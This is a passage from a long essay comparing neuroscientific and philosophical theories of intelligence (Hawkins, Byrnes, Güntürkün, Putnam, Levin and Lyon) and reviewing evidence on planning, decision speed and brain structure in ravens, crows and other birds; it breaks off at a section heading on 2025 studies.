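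If intelligence in this middle sense turns out to be common, the narrow theory would have to explain something else about the neocortex. In the forum thread on dolphins, one participant suggested that the neocortex may have succeeded because it was easy to enlarge rather than because it learned better, but called the idea highly speculative. Another had compared the clusters of neurons in a bird's brain with the layered sheet of a mammal's. When a spherical cluster doubles in radius, it holds eight times as many neurons but has only four times the surface through which their fibres can leave. A sheet that doubles in length and width has four times the neurons and four times the area. The idea would fit Mountcastle's proposal well, since a unit that evolution can copy easily is an advantage whether or not other brains perform the same operation with different parts.

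## Three rival views of where intelligence comes from

Hawkins claims that cortical columns produce intelligence, and that they do so by learning a model of the world and using it to predict. Few of his rivals reject both claims. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, agrees that the brain contains a general learning system but thinks it is far older and larger than the neocortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün and his colleagues argue that birds reached complex cognition without a neocortex, and they look for other features that clever birds and mammals share. A third tradition, going back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, holds that minds do not depend on any particular material. Michael Levin and Pamela Lyon defend a related idea that extends to single cells.

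### A learning system older than the neocortex

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins divides the brain into a "new brain", the neocortex, and an "old brain", which is everything else. This resembles the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and the astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularise. MacLean believed that the human forebrain preserves three formations, inherited from reptiles, early mammals and later mammals. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his comparison of them to "three interconnected biological computers, each having its own special intelligence". He assigned instinct and routine to the reptilian part, maternal care and play to the limbic system, and thought to the neocortex.

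Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen (2020) criticized this picture in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* because psychologists kept teaching it after neurobiologists had dropped it. They object that it ranks living animals on a ladder, although today's lizards are our cousins and have been evolving for as long as we have. It also assumes that evolution adds new parts on top of old ones without changing them, when it mostly modifies existing parts. According to *Art therapy and neuroscience*, reptiles and mammals have corresponding brain structures that differ in size and proportion. Font likewise notes in *Reptiles* that reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as other vertebrate brains.

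The shared plan goes back even further. The lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split off very early, has a pallium, basal ganglia, a cerebellum and a thalamus, as *Five Breakthroughs* reports. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* cites recent studies that trace the neocortex's basic connections, sensory and motor maps, and functions to the first vertebrates. Anatomists used to think the pallium of fish dealt mainly with smell.

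This criticism means that we can't conclude a crocodile is unable to do what the neocortex does just because it doesn't have one. It doesn't refute Hawkins's account of what columns compute, and the six-layered sheet is still found only in mammals.

Byrnes calls the triune brain theory "rubbish", yet considers Hawkins "correct in spirit". Byrnes (revised 2026), in *Two subsystems*, replaces the division between old and new with one between learned and innate. His argument has four premises:

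1. Some parts of the brain start life with a method of learning but no useful content, and everything they contribute to behaviour comes from learning.
2. Such a learner needs signals from elsewhere that determine what it learns, and the animal needs other circuits for whatever must work from birth. The genome builds both into the remaining parts of the brain.
3. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of the learner and of the innate system.
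4. Behaviour becomes more flexible as the learner becomes larger.

He concludes that intelligence comes from a large learner guided by an innate system. On this view, the neocortex is the largest part of the learner in mammals, and birds have their own version.

Byrnes calls the learner the Learning Subsystem. It includes the whole pallium, the striatum (a region beneath the pallium important for learning from reward) and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) records that Byrnes at first included the thalamus and the entire telencephalon (the outer division of the forebrain) in the learner. In 2024 he removed the thalamus and a deep region called the pallidum because they also do other jobs.

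Byrnes compares the learner to an artificial neural network whose connections start with random strengths. The genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, so the learner isn't a blank slate. Not every change with experience counts as this kind of learning. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive with each fight it wins. He treats this as a stored tally, and a larger version of the circuit would do nothing more useful.

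The two subsystems need separate sensory processing, which Byrnes illustrates with a mouse that sees a hawk. An expanding dark shape overhead often means an approaching bird, so a mouse benefits from an inborn connection between that sight and running away. The visual cortex may well learn to detect such shapes, but because it learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, and so cannot wire them to the escape response. The mouse therefore also needs a detector with fixed wiring, which it has in the brainstem.

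People also have innate reactions to things that no fixed detector could recognise. An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory gives the example of a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors, probably in the striatum, link learned concepts to innate responses. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learner and learns to predict a single innate response, such as goosebumps or crying. It strengthens the connections that improve its predictions and weakens the rest, until a learned concept can trigger the response. The essay supports the theory but describes its details as "far from validated".

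#### The evidence for Byrnes's premises

Byrnes supports his first premise partly with evidence about newborns. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face or limbs at birth and gradually takes control of them over the first year and beyond. He also argues from the apparently random wiring of the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells in adults mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection, and in a comparable structure in fruit flies, the wiring differs even between genetically identical animals. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn to use them.

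The randomness argument is weaker for the neocortex. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that connections out of layer four, where Byrnes expects random mixing, are quite specific, and that animals whose eyelids have been closed since birth still have visual neurons tuned to edges at particular angles. Byrnes allows for learning before the eyes open, since waves of spontaneous activity in the retina could provide data to learn from. This is possible, but it makes the premise harder to test, because almost any early ability could then come from earlier learning. To refute him, an experimenter would have to silence the spontaneous activity and still find useful tuning.

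Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, independently support the division itself. Atlases that sort mouse brain neurons by their active genes show the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a few types in enormous numbers. Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning system gains capacity from more copies of the same parts, while swallowing, thirst and itch each need their own circuit. They also reject Hawkins's division into old and new. The atlases fit Byrnes's scheme well, although a region built from repeated parts could still contain useful innate connections.

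For the fourth premise, Byrnes compares how much of the brain the telencephalon occupies.

| Animal | Telencephalon as share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Human | 87% |
| Chimpanzee | 79% |
| Certain parrots | 77% |
| Chicken | 51% |
| Crocodile | 45% |
| Frog | 22% |

The ranking looks right, and it puts parrots beside chimpanzees, as the behavioural evidence suggests. But it is based on the learner's share of the brain rather than its absolute size. Three quarters of a parrot's brain is only a few grams of tissue, so if the learner has to be "massively scaled-up", as Byrnes writes, he must explain why so little is enough. The number of neurons is probably a better measure.

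Byrnes is most speculative about insects. He suggests that the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, is homologous to the human cortex. If so, the learner evolved before vertebrates and insects split, in an ancestor about which he admits biologists know little. This is hard to reconcile with *Five Breakthroughs*, which says the brain before the first vertebrates had counterparts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, but no pallium. Either those earlier animals had a precursor of the pallium that anatomists haven't recognised, or the mushroom body and the pallium evolved separately. Byrnes's account of vertebrates is compatible with both possibilities.

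#### What Byrnes keeps and what he drops

Byrnes keeps Hawkins's idea that one learning algorithm, with modest variations, supports vision, language and planning. He drops the claims that the algorithm requires six layers and that it is new and found only in mammals. The simpler three-layered cortex shades gradually into the neocortex, and he takes this as a sign that both run versions of one algorithm. If so, birds could have inherited the algorithm without the six layers, so it matters less that the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had only the simpler cortex.

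Byrnes and Hawkins also disagree about goals. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals, and infers that machines built on the neocortex's principles would not be dangerous. Byrnes accepts the comparison but replies that nobody plans to build a neocortex alone. A machine that acts also needs something that does the job of the Steering Subsystem, and its behaviour will depend on how engineers design that part. As a design for general intelligence, a theory of columns therefore describes only one of the two components such a machine needs.

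Finding a clever vertebrate whose pallium contributed little to its learning would count heavily against this view, and so would finding a pallium with rich innate skills. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker expect something like the latter, because they think the cortex contains specialised modules that natural selection shaped for particular problems.

### Features that evolved twice

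In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) argue that crows and parrots match great apes in complex cognition, by which they mean abilities such as planning for the future, reasoning about causes, imagining another animal's perspective and transferring a rule to a new task. The part of a bird's brain most involved in these abilities, the nidopallium caudolaterale, lacks layers and columns, so a neocortex is not necessary for complex cognition.

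Their positive argument is more ambitious. Birds and mammals that think in similar ways share certain neural features that their last common ancestor lacked. If evolution arrived at the same features twice from different starting points, there may be few other ways to produce that kind of thinking. They propose four such features, which they call "hard to replace."

- **Many associative neurons in the pallium.** Associative neurons lie between the sensory and motor systems. They can combine information from several senses and hold back a response, so an animal with more of them has more processing available between seeing and acting. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose compare them to the hidden layers of a deep neural network.
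- **An area like the prefrontal cortex.** This area receives information from the rest of the associative pallium and can influence the areas that prepare movement. Its neurons represent whatever matters for the current task, such as a category, a number or an abstract rule. Mammals have the prefrontal cortex, and birds have the nidopallium caudolaterale.
- **A dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas.** Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Here it provides feedback when an action succeeds, and it helps the animal select the information that is relevant.
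- **Flexible activity for working memory.** Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds while the animal uses it. Neuroscientists once thought that neurons did this by firing steadily throughout the delay. Recordings from monkeys now show short bursts, with faster rhythms when a new item enters memory and slower ones that inhibit them. Crows show similar bursts in an area without layers.

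Homology alone would tell us much less about what a brain needs. Two related species may share a feature only because their ancestor had it and nothing removed it. When a feature evolves separately under similar pressures, we have some reason to think it helps with the task.

The same reasoning can also show that a feature isn't necessary. In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex work together during sleep to store memories. Birds lack the direct connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal-like area, along with several of the sleep rhythms seen in mammals. Yet food-storing birds have excellent memories, so excellent memory evidently doesn't require the mammalian arrangement.

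#### How much two lineages can prove

Two successful designs show what works, but showing that a feature is necessary also requires knowing that brains without it fail. If there were k equally accessible ways to provide some ability, and two lineages each arrived at one independently, they would match with probability 1/k. With only two possible ways, they would match by chance half the time, and three independent lineages would all match a quarter of the time.

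Matches on these four features are weaker evidence than four independent matches, which at even odds would happen by chance only one time in sixteen. The features are not independent because the dopamine and the working-memory activity occur in the prefrontal-like area that is itself on the list. Researchers also tend to search bird brains for what they already know from mammals, so they could easily miss something that birds do differently but just as well.

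Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* that birds and mammals both elaborated a core of circuits inherited from a common ancestor. The two groups also shared a pallium and much of the genetic machinery for building it. This common inheritance made them more likely to evolve similar features, so the similarity may mean only that these features are the easiest for vertebrates to evolve.

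A further difficulty is that less clever animals can share brain features with clever ones. Güntürkün and colleagues decline to explain bird cognition by the overall wiring pattern of the pallium, because species of very different ability share that pattern. They ask for comparisons between clever and less clever members of the same class. Their own list of features needs the same test, since pigeons have an area like the prefrontal cortex with a dense dopamine supply, and even crocodiles have a small one. These features could explain differences in ability only if they matter by degree. The 2021 review provides some support for this, since it reports that the area is larger and has more subdivisions in crows and zebra finches than in pigeons and chickens.

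The 2024 article describes its list as speculative and likely to be extended by others, and raises the question of whether it applies to invertebrates. If an octopus were capable of complex cognition but had nothing resembling one of the four features, that feature would be replaceable. The four features would not be sufficient if an animal had all of them in abundance but only simple cognition.

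#### What this leaves of cortical columns

This is less of a problem for Hawkins's theory than one might expect. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that some of the layers and columns in birds' sensory areas evolved separately from those in mammals. By their reasoning, columns may be hard to replace for analysing sensory maps. Hawkins developed his theory by thinking about a finger touching a cup, which involves this kind of analysis.

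Hawkins supposes that cortical columns handle mathematics and politics the same way they handle objects such as cups. Critics reject this extension to thought. Crows apply abstract rules using brain tissue that has no columns. Hawkins could reply that the clustered neurons in this tissue run the same algorithm, but then columns would no longer be evidence for the algorithm.

Byrnes and Güntürkün disagree less than the labels "shared" and "convergent" suggest. Birds and mammals could have inherited the same kind of learning tissue, which Byrnes stresses, and separately evolved a prefrontal-like area from it, which Güntürkün stresses. Their views would conflict only if that area turned out to learn in fundamentally different ways in the two groups.

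### Any material, at any scale

Putnam's argument is older than these disputes and was about mental states such as pain and hunger. In "Psychological Predicates" (1967) he attacked the theory that each mental state is identical to a particular physical state of the brain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain, and can all be hungry.
2. If being hungry simply were a certain physical state, every hungry creature would be in that physical state.
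3. Their brains differ so much that this is very unlikely.
4. So hunger is not a particular physical state.

Multiple realisability is the view that the same mental state can occur in different kinds of matter. Putnam proposed that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its causes, effects and relations to other states. Hunger, for example, might be the state that a lack of food tends to produce and that makes an animal more likely to look for food. He modelled such states on those of an abstract computing machine, which one can specify without saying what the machine is made of.

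If the argument extends to intelligence, cortical columns are one of many ways to be intelligent. This is compatible with Hawkins's account of function, since a silicon machine could predict and learn as a brain does, but not with the suggestion that intelligence requires the internal structure of a mammal's brain. Putnam granted that separate evolution might always lead to the same physical basis, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thought this was an ambitious hypothesis. Güntürkün's claim that some features are hard to replace is a modest version of it.

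#### The reply from neuroscience

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) reply that Putnam's picture doesn't fit how neuroscientists work. When Korbinian Brodmann mapped the areas of the cortex in the early twentieth century, he compared many species. Later researchers used what they learned about vision in monkeys to find the corresponding areas in people. These methods work because similar functions go with similar brain structures. If minds didn't depend on what they are made of, a monkey's brain would be a poor guide to a human's.

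They also accuse Putnam's followers of comparing mental states in less detail than brain states. A person and an octopus count as sharing hunger only if we ignore large differences in what food they want and how they look for it. If we described their brains as loosely, we might find a shared brain state too, and if we described their hunger in as much detail as their brains, they would no longer share it.

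This is a good warning when comparing crows and apes. "Both plan" is a coarse description, and at the same level of detail their brains also match, since both have a dopamine-rich associative area in the pallium. But the reply is weaker for more distant relatives. The methods Bechtel and Mundale describe work best for comparing animals that inherited the same brain regions. Octopuses and humans share neurons but not those regions. A description loose enough to cover both a human brain and an organism without neurons would include little more than the fact that both contain living cells that respond to signals.

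#### Competence as the definition

Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, starts from what a system achieves. He borrows William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. James illustrated this in 1890 by contrasting Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in between and stay there, whereas Romeo finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him.

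In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin argues that this definition doesn't require a brain or even movement. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces* (2022), Chris Fields and Levin describe a problem space as the set of states a system can be in, and the system's actions as ways to move between them. A rat in a maze moves through ordinary space. A cell that adjusts its genes to survive a poison moves through a space of gene activity, and a group of cells that repairs a limb moves through a space of possible body shapes. If the cells reach the normal shape from an unusual starting point, Levin counts this as problem-solving for the same reason we count the rat's detour.

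He also argues from continuity. Every person began as a single cell, and there is no clear moment in development or evolution when chemistry became a mind. Neurons inherited basic components, such as ion channels, from older cells. He therefore expects intelligence to come in degrees, and ranks a system by how far the largest goal it can pursue extends in space and time. A bacterium seeks nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a person may work for something that will happen after their death.

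In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Lyon reaches a similar conclusion by applying biology's usual methods. She objects that cognitive science begins with human abilities and then asks which other creatures have something like them, which is not how biologists study respiration. She treats cognition as the biological function by which an organism senses its surroundings, tells what is good or bad for it, and responds so as to survive and reproduce. Every organism has to do this, so cognition must be at least as widespread as life. Her work helped establish the field of basal cognition, which studies these abilities in organisms and cells with simple nervous systems or none.

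Levin's view is broader than Lyon's, because a machine can have goals without being alive. It is also less demanding than Putnam's, which requires two minds in the same state to share an internal organisation. Levin requires only that a system succeed when circumstances change, so a slime mould might qualify without having any internal state organised like ours.

#### The price of so wide a scope

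Levin and Lyon keep something close to the broad theory in *On Intelligence*, where Hawkins already attributed a degree of intelligence to a pond creature and a tree. They drop columns, reference frames and the general-purpose learning that Hawkins now requires. Their theory therefore covers more systems but is less useful as a design. An engineer who knows that rats and cells both get around obstacles has a test for an intelligent machine but no instructions for building one.

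A definition this wide also risks including everything. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, so one could call the bottom its goal. James's example of the wall helps distinguish the ball from an intelligent system. A ball stops when it meets a ridge, because it cannot move away from the bottom to reach it later. Levin therefore wants researchers to block a system's usual route and see what it does. He defends talk of goals as a hypothesis, justified if it helps people predict and control the system better than chemistry alone would.

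This is a fair test, and cells could fail it. If biologists could predict every limb repair just as easily without mentioning a target shape, Levin's claim about cells would add nothing. Lyon is harder to refute, because she defines cognition by tasks that all living things perform. We can still ask whether a bacterium and a crow perform them similarly enough for one science to cover both. Bechtel and Mundale's warning about coarse descriptions applies here.

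### What each view predicts

None of the rival theories was meant to cover every case, so some predictions below are extrapolated from their premises. For example, Byrnes's theory is about brains, but his distinction between a learner and a stored tally implies a conclusion about slime moulds. For machines, he predicts that developers will need a learner with a steering system. According to Asterisk, he doubts that today's large language models will scale to general intelligence.

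| | Shared forebrain | Convergence | Mechanism does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crows | Intelligent, through an enlarged form of the learner that mammals also have | Capable of complex cognition, through four features that evolved separately | Intelligent, whatever their circuits |
| Octopuses | Intelligent only if they have a large learner and an innate system to steer it | If capable of complex cognition, should have counterparts of the four features | Intelligent, even if their brains share no design with ours |
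| Slime moulds | Not intelligent; at most a few adjustable reactions | No complex cognition | Slightly intelligent, if they get around new obstacles |
| Machines | Need a large learner and a source of goals, but no columns | No direct prediction; may need working counterparts of the features | Intelligent if they reach goals flexibly; Lyon's version covers only living things |

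## Birds, reptiles and fish

A theory of the neocortex could cover animals that don't have one. If birds, reptiles and fish have the same circuit as the neocortex in a different shape, the theory applies to them too. If they get similar abilities from a different circuit, only the more abstract parts of the theory can apply. To tell which is true, we need to know what these animals can do and how their brains do it, and researchers disagree about both.

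### Ravens that save a tool for later

Planning is a useful test because the animal has to act for the sake of something it cannot currently see. The early evidence in birds came from scrub jays, which hid food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the finding did not replicate in Canada jays. Jays also evolved to hide food, so even a solid result might reflect one specialised instinct.

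Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore used two tasks that ravens do not perform in the wild. In one, a stone of the right size opened a box of food. In the other, a person traded food for a token. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. Each bird first learned what the object did. Later, in a different place, it chose from a tray with the useful object and three useless ones, then had to wait for the box or the person to appear. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the bird could eat at once.

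| Wait before the object became useful | Treat on the tray | Trials in which ravens chose the tool | Trials in which ravens chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The ravens chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials and used it in six. Choosing at random would have been right in 20 to 25 per cent of trials. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that habit cannot explain success on a first trial, and that the ravens took time into account, since they resisted the treat more often when the larger reward would come sooner. They conclude that ravens plan across different domains as well as apes do.

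Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, offers a simpler explanation. The ravens had already practised with the useful objects and earned food with them, so they may just have come to value those objects. Lind simulated this with a model in which an object gains value from whatever usually follows it:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what comes next − old value)

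Suppose the food is worth 6 and everything else starts at 0. When a raven first exchanges a token for food, the value of seeing the waiting person rises to 1.2. On the second exchange, the value of the token, which leads to the person, rises to 0.24, and the value of seeing the person rises to 2.16. After the ravens' 35 training exchanges, both values are close to 6, ignoring the small penalty that Lind attaches to each action. Lind set the value of the treat at 2, so a bird that takes whatever it values most will pass up the treat for the token and appear to have self-control and a plan.

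Like the real birds, the simulated ones chose well at first, did worse when the treat appeared, and were nearly perfect when the wait disappeared. In the model, the birds need no sense of time to produce the last result, because every correct choice in that experiment led to food straight away. A simpler model, in which objects could not gain value, failed to reproduce the results.

In the token task, Lind's simulated birds almost never took the treat, whereas the real ravens took it in about a quarter of trials. But Lind only needs to show that the experiment cannot rule out association, and the simulations do show that. Lind also ran the model on a well-known planning study of orangutans and bonobos and reproduced most of its results. If association explains the ravens' behavior, it may explain the apes' as well. The associative explanation therefore lowers our estimate of both ravens and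 apes, and does not restore a gap between animals with a neocortex and animals without one.

### Crows and tools out of sight

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows problems that required using one tool to get another. In the stick version, a crow had to take a short stick, use it to pull a stone out of a tube, and drop the stone onto a platform that released meat. Another compartment held a longer stick that was useless for this. A screen hid each stage from the others, so the crow had to remember what was where.

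Eleven of the fourteen crows mastered the stick version, four of them within twenty trials. Only four mastered the reverse version, in which they had to use a stone to get a stick. In a second experiment, the crows could sometimes get the meat directly, so fetching another tool was unnecessary. Four of eight crows learned to tell when they needed another tool, in 25 to 69 trials. Three of those four took part in a third experiment, where they had to remember which apparatus held the tool rather than which tool was where. All three passed the stick version within twenty trials, but only one passed the stone version.

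Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead. That is a strong claim, given how few birds passed and how much practice they needed. In one stage of training, the crows averaged about 31 errors before they reached the required standard. The results are good evidence that some crows remember hidden objects and use the memory to choose between actions. It is less certain that they run through the whole sequence in advance, and Gruber and colleagues leave open whether the crows represent the entire route or only the main decision points.

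Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a test to answer the objection that animals simply pick the object they value most. The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier planning studies, and they registered their method in advance. The crows first learned that a stick worked on a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook on a food dispenser. Then each trial went as follows:

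1. A crow saw one apparatus with food in it for a minute and moved to the next compartment.
2. Five minutes later, it chose one item from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus with whatever it had chosen.

The crows learned this routine with the tube. In the test, they saw the platform or the dispenser instead, so the stick, which had recently brought the most food, was the wrong choice. Three of the four crows tested chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10, and the fourth in 3. A bird guessing among five items would get seven or more right in fewer than one in a thousand ten-trial tests.

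This result rules out the explanation that worked for the ravens, because a crow with a fixed ranking of objects would not switch between stone and hook. A subtler kind of association might still explain it. The crows had learned which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the platform could bring the stone to mind without any thought of the future. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude associative learning. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow to see whether it still picks the matching tool.

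The two crow studies also almost certainly tested eight of the same birds, so they are not fully independent. Eight of the nine crows in the 2020 study have the same names, sexes and ages as the eight that Gruber and colleagues tested in 2018. Much of the evidence for planning in this species therefore comes from a few individuals. One of them, Saturn, got every trial right in the first tool-sequence task but failed the second task and the later planning test.

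### Comparisons across many tasks

The best evidence that crows have more than special-purpose tricks comes from comparing the same species on many kinds of task. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a review of eight cognitive domains, which found that corvids (the crow family), parrots and non-human primates have similar general abilities. They also cite a later review of 28 domains that reached much the same conclusion. In another study, ravens took a set of tests designed for primates and matched chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

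These reviews combine experiments from different laboratories, with different amounts of training, so they cannot support a precise ranking. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also warns against assuming that skill in one area carries over to others, and calls the evidence that New Caledonian crows have superior physical reasoning beyond their tool use "still uncertain". But if a bird had only a few special-purpose skills, it should do badly on most other tasks, and the reviews did not find this.

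Birds and mammals also make similar mistakes, which are better evidence about their methods than similar scores would be. Pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two quantities apart when the numbers are close. Young corvids go through the same stages as children in coming to understand that hidden objects still exist, and they make the same errors along the way. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* gives evidence that not all of this comes from association. Newly hatched chicks with no relevant experience can walk away from an object they want to get around a barrier.

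Bird species differ considerably in how they learn. Pigeons need more trials than crows to learn an association and more examples to learn an abstract rule, and they are worse at transferring what they have learned to new problems.

### Faster than a primate

On 22 October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen published a study in *Science* that tested crows on a task long used with monkeys and people. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) reported the main result, that the birds made accurate decisions about twice as fast as primates.

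*Вороны приняли решение быстрее людей и макак* (Петрова, 2026), a report in the Russian magazine N + 1, describes an experiment in which two crows watched moving dots on a screen. Some of the dots moved in the same direction and the rest moved at random. The crows pecked a target to show which way they thought the dots were going, and a correct answer earned a mealworm. The share of dots that moved together was 3, 9, 27 or 81 per cent, or zero in some control trials. The crows took 235 milliseconds on average. In earlier studies, macaques took 410 to 600 milliseconds, and people took 450 to 820 when they could answer at their own pace.

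At 81 per cent, the crows were right 99 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026), they were right in 56 to 57 per cent of trials, slightly better than guessing.

While the crows worked, Schmidbauer and Nieder recorded 248 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the area that resembles the prefrontal cortex but has no layers. Similar recordings from monkeys have supported the evidence accumulation model, in which neurons linked to one answer fire faster as evidence for it builds up, and the animal responds when their activity reaches a threshold. The crows' neurons behaved in much the same way. About 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared, activity began to differ according to the direction the crow would choose. It rose faster when more dots moved together, and it reached a similar level about 50 milliseconds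 before each peck. When the crow made a mistake, the neurons' activity matched its choice, not the dots' actual movement.

The crows differed clearly from monkeys in one way. As the share of dots moving together grows, the rate at which activity rises increases linearly in monkeys, but in crows it increased steeply at first and then levelled off, which a logarithmic curve describes well.

*Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) points out that two birds cannot tell us much about crows in general. These two had also each practised for more than 100 sessions, and the human times come from past experiments, not from people tested alongside the crows. The crows' response times are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the model, in which an animal waits for a fixed amount of evidence and so should take much longer when the evidence is weak. The crows took only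 254 milliseconds even when all the dots moved at random. Perhaps they stop collecting evidence early, whatever they have seen, and accept more errors on the hard trials.

The neural result matters more for this debate than the speed. Gradual accumulation of evidence to a threshold seems to occur both in a layered cortex and in a cluster of cells without layers, so the layers are not essential to it. The researchers have described its origin in two ways. The conference abstract *NEURONS IN THE CROW NCL ACCUMULATE EVIDENCE DURING RAPID DECISION-MAKING* (Schmidbauer, 2026) calls the principles "conserved", which suggests inheritance from a common ancestor. Nieder told Live Science that evolution "may have independently developed similar solutions". The recordings fit both accounts because they don't show how the neurons' behaviour evolved.

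### What neuron counts leave unexplained

Corvids and parrots manage all this with brains far smaller than a chimpanzee's, which weighs about 400 grams. They can do so partly because bird neurons are small and tightly packed. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, a bird's brain holds about twice as many neurons as the same volume of primate brain. A larger share of those neurons is also in the pallium, which contains 78 per cent of a songbird's brain neurons and 62 per cent of a parrot's. In primates, the cortex contains only 19 per cent. A rook and a marmoset have brains of equal weight, but the rook has three times as many neurons in its pallium.

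This narrows the gap but does not close it. A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has about 1.28 billion. A chimpanzee has 7.4 billion, roughly six times as many. If the number of pallial neurons determined intelligence, chimpanzees should do far better than ravens on the tests, but they do not.

Perhaps only some of these neurons matter. Crows have about as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because chimpanzees also have associative neurons in other areas. Crows have twice as many associative neurons as ostriches, despite their much smaller brains, which suggests that the number is important among birds.

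Another possibility is that each neuron in a bird's brain does more processing in a given time. A bird's brain is several degrees warmer than a mammal's and its signals travel shorter distances, so each processing step may take less time. The crows' fast decisions fit this idea, but judging the direction of dots is a very short task, and nobody has shown that speed helps crows plan.

The tests may also miss what the extra neurons do. Most measure only whether an animal can solve a problem, and two species that pass may still differ in how much they can learn over a lifetime. A chimpanzee also has a much larger body to control, although that alone is unlikely to explain six billion neurons.

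In a 2019 study for the research group AI Impacts, Tegan McCaslin compared birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons. McCaslin gave 83 people anonymised descriptions of how four species behave in the wild. The species formed two pairs, each with a bird and a primate that had similar neuron counts, and one pair had about twice as many neurons as the other. On balance, the raters judged the species with more neurons to be more intelligent, and they did not rate the birds below the primates. This suggests that the layout of the primate brain has no great advantage when neuron counts are equal.

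With only two species on each side of the comparison, one unusual species could decide the result. The raters depended on what field biologists chose to record and which examples McCaslin selected. They were also judging how clever the behaviour sounded, and people may be impressed by actions that resemble their own even when an instinct produces them. The study is a reasonable first attempt at a measurement few others have tried, but it is weak evidence on its own.

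### Karten, Puelles and the ancestry of the circuit

In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced connections in the brains of pigeons and later other birds. He concentrated on the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large region of the bird pallium that earlier anatomists had associated with reflexes. According to Quanta Magazine, he found that the circuits in this region resembled those of the mammalian neocortex, although they had a different shape. In 1969 Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, and this view dominated the field for decades.

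Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos instead of adult brains. The neocortex grows from the top division of the embryonic pallium, while the dorsal ventricular ridge grows from lower ones. In mammals, those lower divisions produce structures such as the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. Puelles concluded that the neocortex and the ridge must have evolved separately.

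Karten and Puelles disagreed partly about what makes two brain parts "the same". Karten judged by the cells and their connections, and Puelles by the place in the embryo. A study of songbirds by Bradley Colquitt and colleagues, which Güntürkün and colleagues describe, shows how the two criteria can support different answers about the same neurons. The birds' neurons resembled cells from the lower pallium of mammals in the genes that set a cell's identity during development, but resembled cells from the neocortex in the genes that affect how a working neuron behaves.

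In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues reported layers and columns in birds' sensory areas, which was new evidence for Karten's view. These areas take up more than half of the bird pallium. Using chemical tracers that reveal which cells connect to which, the team found the same small circuit repeated many times. The circuit was nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related. Long sideways fibres joined the columns to one another and to other parts of the pallium, much as in mammals.

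The bird circuit differs in some ways from the mammalian one. The bird equivalent of layer four gets much more feedback from other layers than layer four does in mammals, which could change what the circuit computes. The columns in the dorsal ventricular ridge also have no counterpart to the deep layers through which the neocortex sends its output downwards. They pass their output to a separate cluster of cells instead. Hawkins's theory assigns the sensor's location to one of those deep layers, layer six, so if the bird columns also track location, they must do it somewhere else.

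#### Three studies from 2025

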